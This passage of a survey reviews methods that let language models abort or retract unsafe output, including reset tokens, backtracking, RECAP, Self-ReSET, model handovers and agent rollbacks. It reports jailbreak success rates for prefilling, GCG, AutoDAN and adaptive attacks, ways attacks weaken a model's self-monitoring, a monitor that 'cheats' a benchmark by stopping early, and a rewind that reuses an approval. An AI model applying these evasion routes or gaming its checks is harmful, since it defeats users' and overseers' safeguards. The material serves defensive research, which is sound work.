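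A developer can also use repeated sampling, generating several answers and having a classifier choose the safest. This is a true restart, because each attempt begins from the request alone. In tests on the baseline models, the safer of two answers was still unsafe more often than a single answer from a reset model.

If Llama Guard 2 made the choice, monitor error does not explain the baseline's failures, because the same classifier judged the results. The baseline lacks a good fallback. Its second attempt comes from the same policy as the first and tends to fail on the same requests. If the two attempts were independent, Llama would fail both times on only 2.1% of requests, less than the reset model's 2.8%. The reset model, by contrast, was trained specifically to write a safe answer after a reset token.

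### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues then tested four kinds of jailbreak. In *prefilling*, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. *GCG* and *AutoDAN* are automated methods for finding prompts that defeat safety training. The researchers designed the fourth, an *adaptive* attack, to suppress the reset token as well. They assumed the attacker knows the model's weights but cannot use the reset token or change its score.

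The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the share of answers containing a reset in brackets.

| Attack | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, with resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) |
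| Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) |

Resets reduced the success of every attack. They helped most against prefilling, which resembles the training examples because the model did not write the harmful opening itself. Fine-tuning alone made the models reset in 57% to 67% of prefilling cases, but in at most 7% of cases under the other three attacks.

AutoDAN was more effective than the adaptive attack, even though the researchers had built the adaptive attack specifically to defeat the method. They suggest this is because AutoDAN's long prompts differ too much from the training data. The adaptive attack is therefore not the worst an attacker could do, and the researchers consider all the models they tested far from adequately robust.

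Under AutoDAN, Llama reset in 84.5% of cases, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Only 15.5% of the attacks produced no reset, so in at least 21.5% the model must have discarded its draft and then written another harmful answer. In most of its tasks, Recovery RL also failed mainly after the recovery policy had taken over.

As a simple remedy, the paper mentions in a footnote that the provider can return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets and ignore what the model writes next. For Llama under AutoDAN, this would have limited successful attacks to the 15.5% of cases without a reset. But every false alarm would then become a refusal.

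### One network in three roles

The method has all the parts of a safety filter, but they don't have the independence that they have in robotics.

| Part | Recovery RL | Reset token |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | A network trained for reward | The language model |
| Monitor | A separate safety critic | The probability that the same model gives the reset token |
| Switching rule | Switch when the risk exceeds a fixed threshold | Switch when the model picks the reset token |
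| Fallback | A separate recovery policy | The same model, writing on after the token |

Simplex works because engineers can trust the simple controller even when the complicated one fails. The reset method has no comparable part. A prompt that gets the model to write something harmful may also stop it from flagging the text as harmful, and the prompt remains in the context after a reset. The AutoDAN attack on the task policy also weakened part of the safeguard in both Gemma, which rarely reset, and Llama, which usually reset but often produced harmful text anyway.

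Separate networks don't completely remove the problem. Recovery RL trains its critic and recovery policy on the same recordings, so both can be wrong about situations the recordings leave out. But a prompt that misleads a chatbot doesn't necessarily mislead a separate classifier.

A less obvious difference is the switching rule. A safety critic compares its estimate with a fixed threshold. The reset token is chosen only when it is more probable than any ordinary word, so its threshold depends on how predictable the text is. If the most probable ordinary word has a probability of 20%, a reset token at 21% is chosen. In the middle of a stock phrase, where the next word may have a probability of 95%, the reset token can have at most 5% and is not chosen. Its probability is also not an estimate of risk, because training rewards the model's choice rather than the accuracy of that probability.

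There is still a good argument for letting the model monitor itself. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can exploit abilities that the model has but an outside defence lacks, such as knowledge of a rare language. Detection inside the model should improve along with those abilities. They also argue that a built-in detector and a separate classifier are less likely to miss the same cases, so they are useful together.

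Their own method trains the network to produce a warning token in harmful text and otherwise continue as before, and doesn't use it as a fallback. Software monitors the token's probability and can block the answer when that probability exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model. The warning therefore doesn't have to be the most probable next token, and the model doesn't have to write a replacement answer itself.

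*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model can recognise harm even while it continues to produce it. The paper measured how often models refuse when their answer already contains up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15% as this text grew longer. Adding another marker for the start of the assistant's turn brought the rate back to at least 90%. On other models, a detector that reads their internal states kept the refusal rate near 100% at every length.

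So the network can contain the information a monitor needs even when it doesn't act on it. If this holds more widely, the reset token's weak point may be the switch more than the monitor. A developer could then keep detection inside the model and leave the decision to outside software.

### Later tests of the reset token

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a newer 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team includes two of the reset token's inventors. Their own method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety-related training requests, the software starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage and rewards the model only if it recovers.

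The first four rows show the percentage of answers judged safe. The XSTest row shows the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests that sound suspicious.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reset token | Reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (direct requests) | 57.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
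| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 24.4 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress (jailbreaks) | 60.8 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 90.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The reset token made the model considerably safer than before training. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on direct requests but better on jailbreaks, especially Fortress. It also had the lowest score on harmless requests, which fits the earlier evidence of false alarms. RECAP did better than the reset token on all five tests.

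Part of the gap may come from the training algorithm rather than the token, because the reset model was trained with fine-tuning and DPO while its two strongest competitors were trained with reinforcement learning. The result for inserted reasoning is still striking, since the token had originally worked best against prefilling. Llama had resisted over 97% of prefilling attempts, but only 67.5% of answers were safe when the reasoning was inserted.

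This may be partly because the original training used unsafe answers from an existing dataset, which may differ from the model's own mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that models trained on such fixed examples recover poorly from unfamiliar attacks. Their method uses a separate monitor during training to find the point where the model's own reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model then practises recovering from there.

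Another criticism is that a reset deletes harmless text along with the harmful part. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. A reset would delete all of the code. In the chemistry answer, it would delete 39 harmless sentences because of the fortieth. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to delete only the harmful part, but its experiments don't compare this method with the reset token.

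## Retracting part of an answer and practising recovery

If a sentence has about 25 tokens, restarting the 40-sentence chemistry answer makes the model rewrite about 1,000 tokens to remove 25. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being harmful, the new draft has a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful sentence, the same as the original. Rewriting only the last sentence carries a 1% risk.

Sel and colleagues, who developed BSAFE to avoid this waste, distinguish two situations. If the user asks for something harmful, the whole answer is harmful and the model can replace it with a refusal. If the user asks a harmless question and the model adds a sexist remark on the third page of its answer, the user still needs the rest. A retraction suits the second case because, like the recovery policy in Recovery RL, it returns only to a nearby safe state and then lets the task continue.

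### Marking, copying and replacing a passage

When a BSAFE model has written something harmful, it produces a special marker and copies the harmful passage word for word to identify the text to remove. It then produces a second marker, writes a replacement and continues the answer.

Each safety policy can have its own markers, such as one pair for toxicity and another for bias. An operator can therefore make one kind of correction rarer by lowering its marker's score, as with the reset token. Sel and colleagues mention a medical researcher who would need to turn off the rule against giving medical information to study a model's medical knowledge.

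A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 wrote 128,000 questions and answers as training data. The answers begin well, become harmful at one or more points, and include a safe replacement for each harmful passage. As with the reset token, fine-tuning treats the harmful passage as given text and raises the probability of the correction. But here the correction includes a copy of the harmful text, so the model does practise writing harmful sentences, though only in that copy.

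The researchers tested BSAFE on 100 answers that start helpfully and then turn toxic. The model had to continue each answer from the middle of the toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases before the training and 9% after it. With a resetting method from another research group, the rate was 45%. The test answers follow the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, which gives it an advantage. On 300 requests from a separate dataset, BSAFE reduced the rate from 61.0% to 5.7%.

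Scores on two mathematics benchmarks hardly changed, but these tests did not reveal a serious weakness in ordinary chat. When Sel and colleagues had another model compare answers to ordinary chat questions in their follow-up paper, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the comparisons against a standard instruction-tuned model. They blame the generated training answers, which tended to be generic and of lower quality.

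### Deleting a stated number of tokens

The follow-up method, Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF), replaces the copy with a token count. The model produces a category token for the kind of violation, then a command to delete the last $X$ tokens, and continues from the remaining text. In the chemistry answer, it could write the sentence about the poison, mark it as dangerous content, delete 25 tokens and end the answer differently.

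A correction takes 72.6 fewer tokens on average than in BSAFE. According to the paper, this saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model and 5 to 10 seconds on a small local device. But the model has to get the count right. If $X$ is ten tokens too small, part of the poison recipe stays in the answer.

As with a reset, the deleted passage stays in the model's context. A service that displays answers as the model writes them has to hold back a small buffer of text so that a passage can be deleted before it appears.

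The researchers also reversed the way they produced training data. They start with a good answer from the model they want to train, and their software inserts a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the context. They then know exactly how many tokens the model should delete, and the original answer supplies the continuation in the model's own style. A model trained on this data, which they call BSAFE+, won 49.4% of the comparisons on chat questions, practically a tie.

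As printed, the paper's formula for a training example omits the inserted passage from the model's input, which would teach the model to delete harmless text. Presumably the passage is in the context, and the model just isn't trained to write it.

### Rewarding corrections of the model's own text

The first stage is fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples. In the second, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a critic, also a language model, marks where any violations occur. Each answer receives one of five rewards, and reinforcement learning then makes the answers with above-average rewards for that request more likely.

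| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| No retraction, and the answer is safe | +1.0 |
| No retraction, and the answer contains a violation | −1.0 |
| The model retracted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| The model retracted a violation, and the result is safe, coherent and useful | +1.0 |
| The model retracted a violation, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or not useful | −0.2 |

A corrected answer therefore gets the same reward as one that never went wrong. The rewards do not directly penalise deleting too much, as long as the deleted text includes the violation. A model that deleted all 40 sentences of the chemistry answer and wrote a good new answer would also get the full reward. The fine-tuning examples, which stay in the training objective with a small weight, keep the deletions short.

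Sel and colleagues trained five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range of attack success rates across them. The first column uses ordinary harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the second, the attacker inserts harmful text in the middle of an answer. Circuit Breakers is an earlier defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model is about to write something harmful, which leaves incoherent text.

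| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% |
| Fine-tuning on inserted violations (BSAFE+) | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (RLBF) | 1–2% | 3–7% |

When the attacker supplies the harmful text, the fine-tuned models do as well as those that also went through reinforcement learning. But when the model writes the harmful text itself, fine-tuning removes less than half of the failures, and reinforcement learning removes nearly all the rest. So practice on inserted violations seems to prepare a model mainly for inserted violations. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning disappeared when the researchers disabled retraction, which suggests that it came from retracting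 harmful text rather than from avoiding it in the first place.

The method also resisted GCG, which succeeded in 4.7% of cases on one set of requests, whether or not it tried to suppress the retraction tokens.

The two tested models' scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. Few of the benchmark questions could trigger a needless retraction, so these results are weak evidence about how often such retractions happen.

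The critic was correct on about 98% of 100 test cases the researchers wrote by hand. To see how much this accuracy mattered, they repeated the training with a weaker critic, which was correct on 82%. Attack success on harmful requests rose only to between 2% and 4%, and the results for inserted text stayed about the same. Scattered errors probably cancel out over many answers. They would not cancel out if the critic always missed one kind of harm, because the model would earn the full reward for leaving it in.

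### Practising on supplied mistakes

A model can practise recovery only by starting from an unsafe state, so someone has to choose the states. Two training methods for models that reason before they answer take opposite approaches to this choice. Both leave the unsafe reasoning in place, and the model has to change course after it.

Peng and colleagues developed the first, RECAP, after finding that reasoning models tend to follow whatever reasoning they start with. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the others continue it. The largest model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. Starting from the safest model's reasoning instead raised the smallest model's share from 14% to 51%.

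RECAP's training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the reasoning begins with a misleading passage of up to 500 words. A 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five passages for each harmful request, and a classifier helps to select an unsafe one. For harmless requests, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to refuse too much, and its passages argue for refusal. The model being trained writes 16 continuations of each passage. As with the reset token, training applies only to what the model writes after the passage.

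The inserted passages favouring refusal let RECAP improve safety without increasing needless refusals. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means the same training without inserted passages.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
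| Safe answers after inserted flawed reasoning | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests (XSTest) | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests (Fortress) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

The model became less safe when every harmful request came with a flawed passage than when only some did, probably because it never practised starting safely by itself. Inserting safe reasoning worked worse than inserting nothing. The model could earn its reward by following the safe passage, and learned nothing about correcting a flawed one.

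### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues object that supplied passages cover only a few of the ways a model can go wrong, and that its mistakes change as it learns. Their Self-ReSET instead collects the model's own mistakes during training.

The model works through 3,000 requests, half of them harmful, while a streaming monitor checks its reasoning token by token. If the monitor flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning off after the first flagged token and stores the passage up to that point. The store holds 256 passages and drops the oldest first, so they come from recent versions of the model. Training uses stored passages before new requests. The model continues each passage 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a safe and helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The software never stores passages from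 these continuations, which keeps errors from building on earlier errors.

The monitor strongly affects what the model practises. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with GPT-4o's on 2,935 pieces of reasoning and found that it wrongly flagged 104 as unsafe and missed 904 unsafe ones. Nearly everything in the store is therefore unsafe, but many of the model's failures are never stored. After training, the model no longer needs the monitor.

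They tested the method on three models, two of which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. "Jailbreaks" is the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, and "harmless" is the percentage of XSTest requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Jailbreaks | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
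| | Harmless | 91.2 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Jailbreaks | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| | Harmless | 96.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreaks | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| | Harmless | 98.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET did best on jailbreaks with all three models. It reduced needless refusals in the two DeepSeek models but slightly increased them in Qwen3. On Qwen3, RECAP did worse than reinforcement learning with nothing inserted.

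The comparison may understate RECAP. Its code was not public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version with an all-or-nothing reward, whereas the original uses a graded one. When Peng and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward in RECAP, safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 88.8% to 82.2%. The two papers' scores are also not on the same scale. Before any training, DeepSeek-Llama-8B gave 24.4% safe answers on WildJailbreak in one paper and 48.8% in the other.

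### Does recovery carry over from supplied mistakes?

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a model on fixed examples of wrong mathematics solutions and their corrections. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong solutions, but much worse at correcting the solutions it was now producing itself. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts worked better, and improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points over the original model.

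There is also a selection effect, since the mistakes that remain in a model's answer are the ones it failed to notice. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own answer. On average, 14 models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections closed about three quarters of this gap, so examples can teach a model to check what it has written. But the models could recognise most of these inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a habit of checking would not help much with the rest.

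A model can also sometimes recognise that it didn't write an inserted passage. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences, and never mistook its own text for inserted text.

Still, RECAP shows that some of the skill carries over. It also made models safer on jailbreaks with no inserted text. In those cases, the model reconsidered its reasoning 74.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% after reinforcement learning alone. Learning only to distrust inserted text would not explain this increase.

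Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly. They collected unsafe reasoning from WildJailbreak and had each model continue it, either from the first 50 tokens or from the whole passage. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning supplied | Before training | Reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 50 tokens | 13.7 | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
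| | All | 8.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 50 tokens | 17.9 | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| | All | 13.0 | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 7.5 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| | All | 2.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

RECAP helped the Llama model a lot and the other two only a little, while Self-ReSET was well ahead in most comparisons. But when attackers disguised the harmful aim inside reasonable-looking steps, Self-ReSET recovered in only 23.5% of cases with the first model and 37% with the second, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

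These results fit the argument against supplied mistakes, but they don't show that the source of the mistakes causes the problem. In this version of RECAP, the original DeepSeek-Qwen-7B wrote the flawed passages for all three models. DeepSeek-Qwen-7B therefore practised on passages its original version had written, yet it recovered least often of the three. The Llama model practised on another model's passages and did best with short ones. The test passages probably came from the original models too, because each model's percentages fit a single set of passages roughly equal in number to the original model's failures on WildJailbreak.

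The fixed mistakes in the mathematics experiment also came from the model as it was before training, so in both cases the supplied mistakes may have been more outdated than foreign. Self-ReSET keeps its passages current, but it also cuts them where the harm begins, while RECAP's have a preset length. An experiment that filled Self-ReSET's store once and never refreshed it could separate the effects of these two differences.

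Transferring the skill in the other direction seems easier. *BODHI* (2026) inserted misleading steps into partial mathematics solutions. Models trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often than models trained to imitate another model's solutions, with gains of 4% to 29% across four models. There may be a further benefit. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found with five models that safety training on a model's own output balanced safety and reasoning ability better than training on fixed examples.

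Thananjeyan and colleagues also used both sources, training first on recorded violations and then updating from the robot's own experience. In their case, though, the recordings contributed most, perhaps because the obstacles stay in place while the policy changes.

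## What stopping and undoing can repair

A model cannot take back a sentence that someone has already read, however well it has learned to recover. What an abort can repair depends on whether the system is safe once it stops and whether anyone can undo what it has already done. These two conditions are easy to confuse because both usually hold for an unreleased draft, but in other situations one can hold without the other.

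| Situation | Is it safe to stop now? | Can anyone undo the earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| A draft that nobody has seen | Usually | Yes, by deleting it |
| An answer that appears word by word | Usually | No, the reader has seen them |
| An agent that has deleted a website's old files but not installed the new ones | No, the site is down | Yes, from a backup |
| An agent that has paid a deposit but not sent the contract | Perhaps not, the deal may lapse | Only if the recipient returns the money |
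| A car heading for an obstacle | No | No |

The system needs a safe way to continue when stopping is dangerous, and the software has to check permanent steps before they take effect. The agent that has paid the deposit may need both.

### When silence does harm

The model can recover from every violation-free prefix only if it can always end its answer safely. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they no longer want to live. The model begins a supportive reply, but a monitor reacts to the subject and cuts the reply off mid-sentence. This doesn't violate a constraint against harmful text, but it may violate a constraint against harm to the person, who is still in danger and has just lost the help they were reading.

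Developers don't treat silence as safe when a user is in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes replies that give crisis resources and connect people with someone they trust when needed. Anthropic lets its model Claude end some conversations, but Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation* reports that Claude is not supposed to do this when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. These policies don't show how a broken-off reply affects someone in distress.

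A test that counts every stop as safe can hide the problem. In the driving simulation of Pandya and colleagues, the monitor without a fallback got its low failure rate this way. They say it gets to "cheat" by ending the run before the crash. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers has the same flaw, because it scores an empty reply as harmless whether the user wanted a poison recipe or was in crisis.

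Stopping one component can also cause trouble in the software around it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 58 failed runs of a system in which one model, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The filter had worked, but the script couldn't properly handle a refusal. Wang and colleagues count a stop as safe termination only if the task specification provides for it, for example by letting the agent abstain or pass the problem to someone else.

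### Fallbacks in use in 2026

The simplest fallback is a refusal. This is appropriate when a user wants something harmful, but it doesn't help a user whose harmless request set off a false alarm. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that, for several Claude models, safety classifiers can decline a request before any output or partway through an answer. It tells developers to discard any partial answer.

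This advice means discarding the first 39 sentences of the chemistry answer, even though they would be useful by themselves. Keeping a partial answer is safe only if the missing part doesn't matter. If the fortieth sentence had been a warning never to mix the cleaner with bleach, removing it would have made the other 39 more dangerous.

A restart can produce a complete answer, but something has to change between attempts. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, and recommends using a different model.

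In the Claude apps, this handover is automatic unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the software reruns the blocked request on a less capable model in the same conversation. It shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. The software does not rerun attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning on another model. Developers who use Anthropic's models in their own products must turn the handover on, and can list up to three models to try in order.

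The arrangement resembles Simplex, with a capable component in charge and a more limited one in reserve. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities, so a model that could do less damage may be allowed to answer requests that a stronger one is not. Unlike with the reset token, a separate network writes the second answer. But nobody can yet verify an older language model the way engineers can verify a simple flight controller. The older model also has its own safety checks and may refuse too. Anthropic expects most legitimate requests blocked on Claude Fable 5, its more capable model, to get a helpful answer after the handover.

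Users may not notice a handover unless the software shows it. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for a safeguard in Fable 5 that left users to guess why an answer had changed. The company replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. This visibility matters to researchers because they need to know which model they are testing.

Handing a conversation to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is that the help will be too good, but OpenAI has used handovers for almost the opposite purpose, to give people in distress better help. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* describes a plan to pass conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer. OpenAI was using a router for sensitive conversations by October 2025, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

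The companies' systems also differ in how long the switch lasts. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that OpenAI's router chooses a model separately for each message and switches only temporarily. The Claude apps stay on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and Anthropic's developer service keeps using it for about an hour. Staying on the fallback model avoids repeated switching, but after one false alarm the user may have a weaker model for a long time.

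A system can also involve a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that parents can link their account to their teenager's, and that OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A person can help in ways that a reply on a screen can't, but may arrive late, and nobody can recall a notification sent by mistake.

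The last option is to end the conversation. Claude can do this, and Tom's Guide quotes Anthropic as calling it a last resort, for when several attempts to redirect the user have failed or the user asks Claude to end the chat. The user can't send more messages in that chat, but Anthropic explains that they can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending the chat therefore does little to stop a determined user. It may still help if the conversation itself had led the model to behave unsafely, because a new chat starts without that text.

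### Holding text back before release

Text stays reversible until release, so a service can gain time by holding it in a *buffer*. Suppose the model writes $v$ tokens per second, the monitor recognises a harmful passage $L$ tokens after it begins, and each check takes $\tau$ seconds. The reader sees none of the passage if the service delays every token by at least

$$\frac{L}{v}+\tau.$$

If a model generates 50 tokens per second and a monitor takes 10 milliseconds to check a complete 25-token sentence, the text must be delayed by 0.51 seconds. The reader waits only once, because the text then arrives at normal speed. Holding back a complete 1,000-token answer would take 20 seconds. The short buffer is enough for the chemistry answer, but not for cases where several sentences are harmful only in combination, because the reader will already have seen the first ones.

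In Anthropic's service for developers, the available fallback depends on whether text has already been released. A developer can ask for an answer all at once or as a stream. If a classifier stops an answer that the service is still holding back, the software drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over. In a stream, the partial text stays, a marker shows where the models changed, and the fallback model continues from that text. This may make the fallback model's job harder, because it has to work from text that a classifier has just stopped.

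Agents can hold back actions in a similar way. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes reversible changes on a private copy and puts outward-facing actions in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence of actions before releasing anything, so it can find violations that no single step reveals. In tests, this reduced irreversible failures with "modest approval and latency overhead".

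An outbox cannot hold an action whose result the agent needs to continue. For example, an agent that must book a hotel and then a matching train has to know whether the hotel accepted the booking. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that some web agents instead simulate an action before taking it. Submitted forms and sent messages can't be rolled back on live websites, so these agents use a learned model of the site to predict what will happen, and the protection is limited by the accuracy of that prediction.

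### Restoring an agent's files and context

An agent that works on files in a folder can undo much more. The software saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current state, and can later *restore* it. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a checkpoint covers the agent's files and its context, the text it works from. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

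Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. After a failed submission, the agent learns only which requirement failed first. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carrying on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restoring files and context, with the note | 87.8% |
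| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than never rolling back. When only the context is rolled back, the agent works from an outdated description of the files. Without the note, it is likely to repeat its mistake.

Agents also face the choice between restart and retraction, and one task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. A smaller model had to repair a library for astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files, but it chose a wrong setting that overwrote them. When it carried on, it made new damaged files whose contents didn't match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning, it recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and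 met every requirement.

The tasks probably favour this method, because the researchers wrote them around operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting with notes from earlier attempts lowered it to 70.8%. These tests also measure completed work rather than safety, and the agent had a reliable program to detect when something was wrong.

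Going back does not help if the agent then follows the same bad plan. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyse the logs of 95 failed runs. According to that analysis, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In most of these runs, the error occurred early but showed up much later, so a recent checkpoint would already contain it. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements.

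### Payments that a restore repeats

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. A message the agent has already sent stays in the recipient's inbox, even if the software changes the transcript. The restore can make things worse, because the agent no longer has a record of sending the message.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

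Banks usually catch a repeated request by its reference number. This works for ordinary programs, which send the identical request after a crash. But a language model rewrites the request and makes up a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. In a test with a simulated bank, the payment went through twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another of their scenarios, an employee obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent and uses the same approval to delete a different customer's data. The reuse worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals, which the rewind could not change.

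Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all of them. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. They have proposed, but not yet built, a remedy that would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new action with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment under a new number, the software would return the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

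### What should survive an abort

Bob's second payment happened because the restore erased too much, but other failures happen because something harmful stays behind. The AgentRewind results suggest a compromise, which is to remove the text of the failed attempt but keep a short note about it. The agent did much better with the note than without it, but much worse when the full text also stayed in its context.

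*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for what the note may contain. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later gets stuck. After a rollback to before the search, "the key was in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is false. The method therefore keeps general knowledge and a history of earlier attempts, and leaves out all claims about the current state. It also returns to the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, so the agent loses as little work as possible. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over competing methods.

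The opposite rule applies to actions outside the system, which a restore does not reverse. If the agent paid Bob before the restore, "I have paid Bob" is still true afterward, and the agent needs to know it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and a log of actions in a separate store that the agent can't change and a rollback doesn't erase.

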